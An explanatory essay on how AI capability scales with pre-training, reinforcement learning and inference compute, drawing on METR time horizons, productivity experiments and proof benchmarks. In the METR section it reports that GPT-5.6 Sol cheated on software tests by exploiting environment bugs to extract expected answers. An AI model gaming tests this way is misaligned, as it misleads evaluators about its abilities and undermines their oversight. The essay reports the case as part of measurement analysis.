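Scores from later models can't easily settle whether the ceiling is real. A score of 93% would fit both this curve and one that rises to 100%. Only scores clearly above 95% would contradict the ceiling. Testing the rest of the curve also requires reliable compute figures, which developers do not always publish. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's. Models from different companies also differ in data and methods, so a line through their scores does not isolate the effect of compute. Shukla suggests that some early models sit above the curve because they had better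 architecture or data.

When a model already answers most of an exam correctly, its score has little room to rise. But going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, which may matter much more on a task with many steps than on an exam.

### Whether the training text contains the skill

A model trained on web text learns whatever makes web text easier to predict. Early on, this helps with almost every task, because even explaining a proof requires basic skills such as writing a sentence. Later, much of what it has left to learn may be forum slang, celebrity gossip and the habits of individual bloggers. Learning these probably still helps with new mathematics, but only slightly. The loss can therefore keep falling as scaling laws predict while most of the extra compute goes into learning things that barely improve a rare skill.

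Developers can avoid much of this waste by choosing text that uses the skill more often. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, models learn common skills first. If the frequency of the ith most common skill is proportional to i^(−1.1), making a skill ten times more common moves it from, say, 8,000th place to about 1,000th, so a model with room for an eighth as many skills could learn it.

Ordinary web text contains too few proofs, which limits how well a model does mathematics. The mathematics itself is not unusually hard to predict. A good model often has a lower loss on a difficult proof than on a stranger's blog, because the proof has a logical structure and the blog is full of odd word choices and unfamiliar names.

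Krajewski and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained one set of models on their main mixture, which was 15% code and 10% mathematics, and another only on C4. Compute for the C4 models ranged from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 6,000-fold increase. Their scores on eight general tests rose smoothly to well above chance, but their scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Much larger runs on C4 might have done better. The mathematics in the main mixture consisted of reasoning problems, so some of that mixture's advantage may come from practice on text that resembles the test.

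Carefully chosen data also lets a model reach the same score with less compute, which amounts to a gain in algorithmic efficiency. But suitable text for the rarest skills is scarce, so developers may have to generate it with other models or pay experts to write it. Ten times more compute improves such a skill less if the additional text rarely involves it.

### From scores to paid work

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score doesn't show how much a better model helps someone do their job. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measured this in two randomised experiments.

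The first study, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), recruited 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 short tasks translating English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for good grades. An average task took ten minutes without a model and just under seven with any of the models.

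Among translators who had a model, ten times more training compute was associated with 12.3% less time, a grade 0.25 points higher out of 7, and 16.1% higher earnings per minute. These results are statistically strong. Most of the gain went to slower translators, whose time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

Merali's second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered a wider range of work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were given tasks such as checking a vendor contract, analysing an experiment or making slides. They again worked alone or with one of 13 models, and professionals in the same field graded their work. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

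Here, ten times the compute was associated with only about 6% less time, or a minute and a half per task. The p-value of about 0.31 corresponds to a 95% range from roughly 16% less time to 6% more, so chance could easily produce an effect of this size. The effect of release date is clearer. Each year of progress cut the time by about 8%.

Merali estimates how much of that progress came from compute by comparing two annual rates. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which at the estimated effect would save 4.8% of the time each year. The total saving was 8.3% a year, and Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 percentage points to better algorithms and data. The paper gives compute's share as 56% in one place and 58% in another, and dividing the rounded rates gives 58%.

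Both figures are much less certain than they look. The estimate for compute is so imprecise that its true share could be anything from none to all of the saving. Newer models also usually have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation doesn't hold release date constant, so some of the gain credited to compute may come from the methods. The same problem could affect the translation results.

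The second experiment also shows that better model output doesn't always lead to better finished work. Merali had the models do some of the writing and analysis tasks without a person. Ten times the compute raised their grades by about half a point out of 7, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 regardless of which model they used. They improved the drafts of weaker models but made those of the strongest models worse.

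Having a model did not raise earnings by a statistically significant amount on tasks that required several steps in other software. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so the experiment may understate the gains from a model that can operate the software itself.

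## How small gains in accuracy affect long tasks

Most paid work takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore make a large difference on a long task. This is the main argument that the gains in usefulness from more compute need not shrink when the gains in accuracy do.

### Compounding

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p^n, so the longest task it can finish with a success rate of s has

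n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% per step, the model has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% it has even odds at 138 steps, and at 99.75% at 277. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but each one doubles the length. When errors are rare, halving the error rate always doubles the length.

The length of task a model can complete shrinks quickly if the user needs better than even odds of success. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task, but for a 99% chance, the task can be only one step long.

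Even though small gains in accuracy compound over many steps, scaling exponents are so small that much longer tasks still take far more compute. If errors per step fell in proportion to Chinchilla's reducible loss, ten times the compute would remove 30% of them and let a model complete tasks 1.43 times as long. A model that could complete 69 steps would reach 98 after one tenfold increase, 140 after two and 200 after three. Each increase adds more steps than the last, but doubling the length still takes about 90 times the compute. Average loss is a poor guide to errors on particular tasks, so the real figure could be much better or worse.

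### Adding numbers for a very long time

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the argument on a task that needs almost no skill. To separate execution (carrying out steps) from planning (choosing them), they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because it was given both the words and the dictionary, the model did not have to plan the steps or supply any knowledge of its own.

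The first test used one word per turn and seven open models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so errors must have become more common as the task went on. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, but at most four sizes per family were too few to fit a scaling law.

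To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers changed the record of each model's earlier answers. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than on turn 1, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the errors. This drop almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, even in larger models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

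Self-conditioning cannot explain the short task lengths, because the strict measure ends a task at the first mistake. It matters more in ordinary work, where a model could fix that mistake, but making it raises the chance of another.

In the last test, models that reason before answering had to add up as many words as they could in a single turn. The table shows the longest sums they got right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each length if errors were independent.

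| Model | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so a buyer might see no reason to prefer one. But on long sums, GPT-5 lasts 18 times longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experiment shows that small differences in accuracy can compound, but it gives little evidence of how much they compound in real work. A short computer program could add the numbers without error, and the sum is easy to split into parts. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks offer many possible actions and often have several correct plans.

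### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length on more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

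A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker. METR excludes jobs that split easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that standard Sinha and colleagues' sums are not long tasks.

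*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that the compounding model explains METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate.

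The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 18%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's original suite were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 9%. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, which puts the 80% horizon at 20% of the 50% horizon.

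Compared with a constant failure rate, then, models do worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula from survival analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(λt)^k),

where t is the task's length, λ sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a k below 1 means that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has lasted. Every model had a k below 1. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value at about 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon 15% of the 50% horizon. For people, k was about 0.37.

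An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem. But the same pattern appears if some tasks are harder for it than others. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 0.1% per minute on half of its tasks and 2% per minute on the rest. It would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 50% of 112-minute tasks. The first length is 21% of the second, although the agent's failure rate never changes within a task. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same risk, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

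Halving the error rate may therefore more than double the horizon. With k at 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout a task makes the horizon 3.2 times longer. According to Hamilton, larger models have a lower λ, but k shows no relation to model size. Lowering λ lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but they give very different estimates at high success rates. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under Hamilton's formula than under METR's curve. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so nobody knows how long a task current models can complete with 99% reliability.

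### Faster growth, weaker measurements

METR's first paper found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old suite gave 109 days since 2024, so part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

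| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March. The last row comes from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). That row's interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to locate its limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

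Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment, for instance to extract source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR (2026) had found no public model that cheated more often in the same setup. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks.

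METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continued along an exponential trend on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

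Horizons are also shorter in real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, well below the 16 hours Mythos Preview had reached on METR's suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

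The same figures still show rapid growth. The October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam points to slower growth at 80% success. The two findings are compatible, and the 80% figures are a better guide to what users can delegate when they can't check every result.

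### Errors that more accuracy does not remove

Compounding makes long tasks possible only if errors keep getting rarer at every step. Several arguments suggest that some of them won't.

In factual writing, one mistake often leads to another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from three families of models. Among the Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as likely in the largest (8 billion). Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

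The paper's own data do not support such a broad conclusion. On one set of questions, the share of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims that were unsupported rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% by the end, a relative increase of about 14%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The large model's accuracy falls more but remains much higher throughout. Still, a forecast that applied the large model's initial error rate to the whole answer would underestimate its errors.

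Majumdar argues that many tasks have a reliability ceiling that no amount of compute can raise. He defines it as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. For example, if eight outputs are equally likely and the prompt narrows them to two, it removes two of the three bits of uncertainty and R* is 2/3. The best possible model would then pick the right output half the time. If every hundredth step of a task is a guess like this, an otherwise flawless model has only even odds of completing 100 steps.

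A model can raise the ceiling by looking up missing information or asking the user, unless the right answer depends on taste. Majumdar notes that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. But current models might share a weakness in writing that later models will overcome, so the scores alone don't prove that a ceiling exists.

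For proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 1. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so Majumdar's theory gives no reason to expect horizons on them to stop growing, though it does argue against extending the trend to work with vague instructions. He also shows that occasional corrections by a perfect checker would limit how far errors accumulate. Such checking is easier to arrange for code than for an essay.

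A single hard step can also block a task. If a model has a 20% chance of finding the key idea in a proof, it completes the proof at most 20% of the time, however carefully it does the other steps. If it has no chance, repeated attempts do not help. A model that always fails on the same third of tasks of a given length may be missing an ability rather than making careless errors. More compute might supply that ability, but we cannot use the compounding formula to predict when.

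### Why pre-training does not explain the whole trend

While training compute grew, developers also spent more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning at the time of use, and improved their methods and the software that lets models use tools. Dividing the growth in horizons by the growth in training compute therefore does not isolate the return to scaling.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not add up four numbers in one turn at the required accuracy, while R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than 100. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. The horizon for models tested this way had doubled about once a year since 2019. Over seven years, yearly doubling gives a 128-fold increase, compared with about 4,000-fold for doubling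 every seven months. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is rough, but written reasoning and the training that goes with it probably account for much of the difference.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that if reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, growth in time horizons will slow once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning and much bigger training runs might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. Both changes in training had happened by then, but progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate. The record does not show a simple link between progress and either kind of training.

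Progress can also speed up without faster growth in compute. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-defined tasks, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

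Pre-training still contributes to performance on long tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' first test, none of the models could reason before answering, and the larger ones in each family still got further before failing. Measuring that contribution on realistic tasks would require models that differ only in pre-training compute, with the same later training and tools.

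## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on thinking time

A developer with ten times more compute can also spend it on reinforcement learning, or on letting the finished model think longer about each question. Researchers have measured the returns to both for only a few years, and mostly over narrower ranges of compute than for pre-training.

### One score for thousands of tokens

In pre-training, a model can learn from every token, because the text shows which token came next. In reinforcement learning, it usually gets one score for an entire attempt. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) let a model write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution for each mathematics problem, then gave the whole attempt a single score.

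If the score is pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. By comparison, 14,336 tokens of ordinary text carry about 40,000 bits for a model with Chinchilla's loss. Most of that is unpredictability that no model can learn, but the reducible part still comes to about 5,000 bits. Ord's own summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* is that an hour of RL offers a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much information as an hour of pre-training.

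The number of bits in a training signal is a crude measure of how much it helps a model. One bit about whether a proof works may help more than thousands of bits about a blogger's word choice, which is why RL can be useful even though it provides few bits.

The score is also hard to learn from because it doesn't separate the good steps in an attempt from the bad ones. In the type of RL that Khatri and colleagues started from, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so training penalizes a good first step in a failed attempt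 as much as the mistake that made it fail. It takes many attempts to average this out.

If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 85% of the time when the model has a 1% chance of passing, and 98% of the time when it has a 0.1% chance. Models learn less from long tasks for the same compute, because they pass them less often and each attempt uses more compute. If attempts are ten times longer, the same compute yields a tenth as many scores.

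### Ord's estimate of 10,000 times

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts how Ord used them to compare the returns from each. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, over roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

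His figure makes sense if the scores follow an S-shaped curve. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4, and going from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore roughly doubles the odds, and a tenfold increase in inference compute quadruples them. A model that starts at 20% reaches 50% after one tenfold increase in inference compute and 80% after two. With RL compute, it takes four tenfold increases to reach 80%, passing through 33%, 50% and 67%.

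Epoch AI accepts that thinking longer is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, and says that Ord's comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly fit his estimate. But it considers the evidence weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and outsiders don't know how the training was set up. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

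Better RL methods could change the estimate substantially. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though they tested it with far less compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so the 10,000-fold increase in compute would become 100-fold. Ord's number is a reasonable interpretation of early OpenAI models' results on one exam, but it is too uncertain to use as a general estimate of the gains from RL compute.

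At first, developers could multiply RL compute without adding much to total training compute because they used so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. OpenAI had already increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord wrote in the discussion thread that he did not think growth in RL was sustainable and expected developers to return to pre-training for some of their gains.

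### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether RL has scaling laws of its own. (A GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip.) Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured how often the model solved them. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

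where R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With B at exactly 2, a model achieves 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Ten times more compute therefore adds about half of the total gain if the developer starts at C_mid, but only about 1% if the developer starts at ten times C_mid.

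The best recipe had a ceiling of about a 61% pass rate, with a margin of 2 percentage points. Calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a recipe that does better in a small experiment can do worse in a large one. Other changes, such as how the program scales the scores within a group, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

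For the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the result at 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the later measurements. This is impressive for RL, which is often unstable, but the forecasts covered only a two- to threefold increase in compute. The researchers also tested the models on problems from the same collection as the training problems, where performance is easiest to predict.

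### What researchers found in 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* questions how reliably anyone can estimate the ceiling of the S-shaped curve. The curve levels off only after a very long run, and before that, many different ceilings fit the data about equally well. The paper therefore uses a logarithmic formula, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points to the score. It also finds that a model's loss after pre-training predicts its score after RL.

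In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the logarithmic and S-shaped formulas. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, the curves were often almost identical. After that, a run on mathematics problems alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve. A run with 5,000 added coding problems began to level off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

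The 2026 results support Khatri and colleagues' claim that RL performance is predictable over small increases in compute, but not the idea that one formula always works. None of these language-model studies tested a forecast across a tenfold increase in RL compute.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied how reinforcement learning scales with compute in much smaller networks that play video games. The researchers gave each trained agent an Elo rating based on which agents scored higher on the same levels. Ten times the compute added about 241 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other, close to the 242 in Thompson and colleagues' chess data. At that rate, an agent with ten times the compute would win about four times out of five. The Elo ratings extrapolated well to much larger runs, but the agents' average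 scores did not. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every reinforcement learning task has a scaling law, because in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

How well RL works also depends on the model it starts from. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth as much RL compute. Some of the benefit of more pre-training may therefore appear only after RL.

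### Thinking longer and trying again

Users can spend inference compute on longer reasoning or on repeated attempts. When a model reasons for longer, it can build on what it has already worked out. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, the model has a 1% chance of finding each one per try, and it can tell when it has found the first. It then needs about 200 tries on average, 100 for each idea. If it started over with each attempt, it would have to find both ideas in the same attempt, which would take about 10,000 attempts on average.

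Extra tokens help only if the model can use them, and much of the benefit of RL comes from training it to do so. Ord and Epoch AI largely agree on this. Ten times more RL compute may therefore not help much unless users then pay for longer answers.

Separate attempts are easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

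coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table shows the coverage for three problems of different difficulty.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

As long as the chance of solving a problem is small, making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by almost ten. Past about 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, more attempts add little. But when a test mixes problems of many difficulties, each tenfold increase makes success likely on a new group of problems. The average in the table rises by 22, 32 and 30 points, which would look like a fairly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

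*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of steady improvement. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. That is a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts.

If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. RL can raise or lower p. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80% and zero. Its average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%, but its coverage after 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

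However, on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

To see what had changed, the researchers sorted 16 answers per question by strategy. The average number of strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers. Those strategies may have been new, or the original model may have used them too rarely to show up in 16 attempts.

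### Choosing the right answer

Coverage measures only whether at least one attempt is correct. Extra attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is correct.

One way to choose among a model's answers is to take the most common one. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. After ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that the right answer has appeared at least once, but as the number of attempts grows, the most common answer becomes almost certain to be the wrong one. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, while voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred.

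A program can check some answers automatically, but an imperfect checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so making more of them does not change the result. With f at 1%, a model that is right 10% of the time ends up with a right answer 92% of the time, while one that is right 0.1% of the time does so only 9% of the time.

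Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that model-written programs often passed the standard tests but failed more thorough ones, and that this happened more with weaker models. Repeated attempts therefore could not always bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one. When a wrong program harmed the user, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

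In December 2024, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of puzzles made from coloured grids, using 6 samples per task. With 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. This roughly halved the number of failures, but each tenfold increase in compute added only about 5 percentage points on average. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first estimated that the smaller setting cost about $20 per task, which would put the larger one at about $3,400. It later raised its estimates roughly tenfold, to about $200 and $30,000.

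### Ten times the money on unsolved problems

Mathematical proofs are well suited to repeated attempts because a computer can check them almost perfectly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and both mathematicians and models can use it. Epoch AI used Lean in September 2026 for a test of 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains how the test's problems were chosen. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked the unsolved ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This made the selection much harder than usual. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded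 only 1 to 2% of the time, mostly on easier ones.

Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models could use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

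Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved 5 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. The scored run had solved 2 for about $20,000, so the total cost was about 11 times as high for 2.5 times as many solutions. On average, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each.

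That comparison is misleading, partly because the scored run allowed more spending than its $300 limit implies. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test program used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during this run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it was over the limit. The model also saw the wrong prices while it worked, so it may have paced its work differently than it would have with a true $300 budget.

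| | Limit per attempt | Total cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored run, with the limit applied afterwards | $300 | About $20,000 | 2 |
| Scored run, as it actually happened | About $550 | About $37,000 | 3 |
| All attempts | Varied | Over $220,000 | 5 |

Actual spending rose about sixfold, and the number of solutions rose from 3 to 5. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of spending, because the agent's setup also changed in the later attempts and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that the additional attempts are not a benchmark result and suggests testing the effect of larger budgets systematically.

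GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in every attempt, six for one and four for the other, and no attempt cost more than $271. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. Every solution to these last three conjectures cost more than $300, so repeating the attempts under the original limit would not have produced any of them. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, and failed attempts accounted for almost all the spending.

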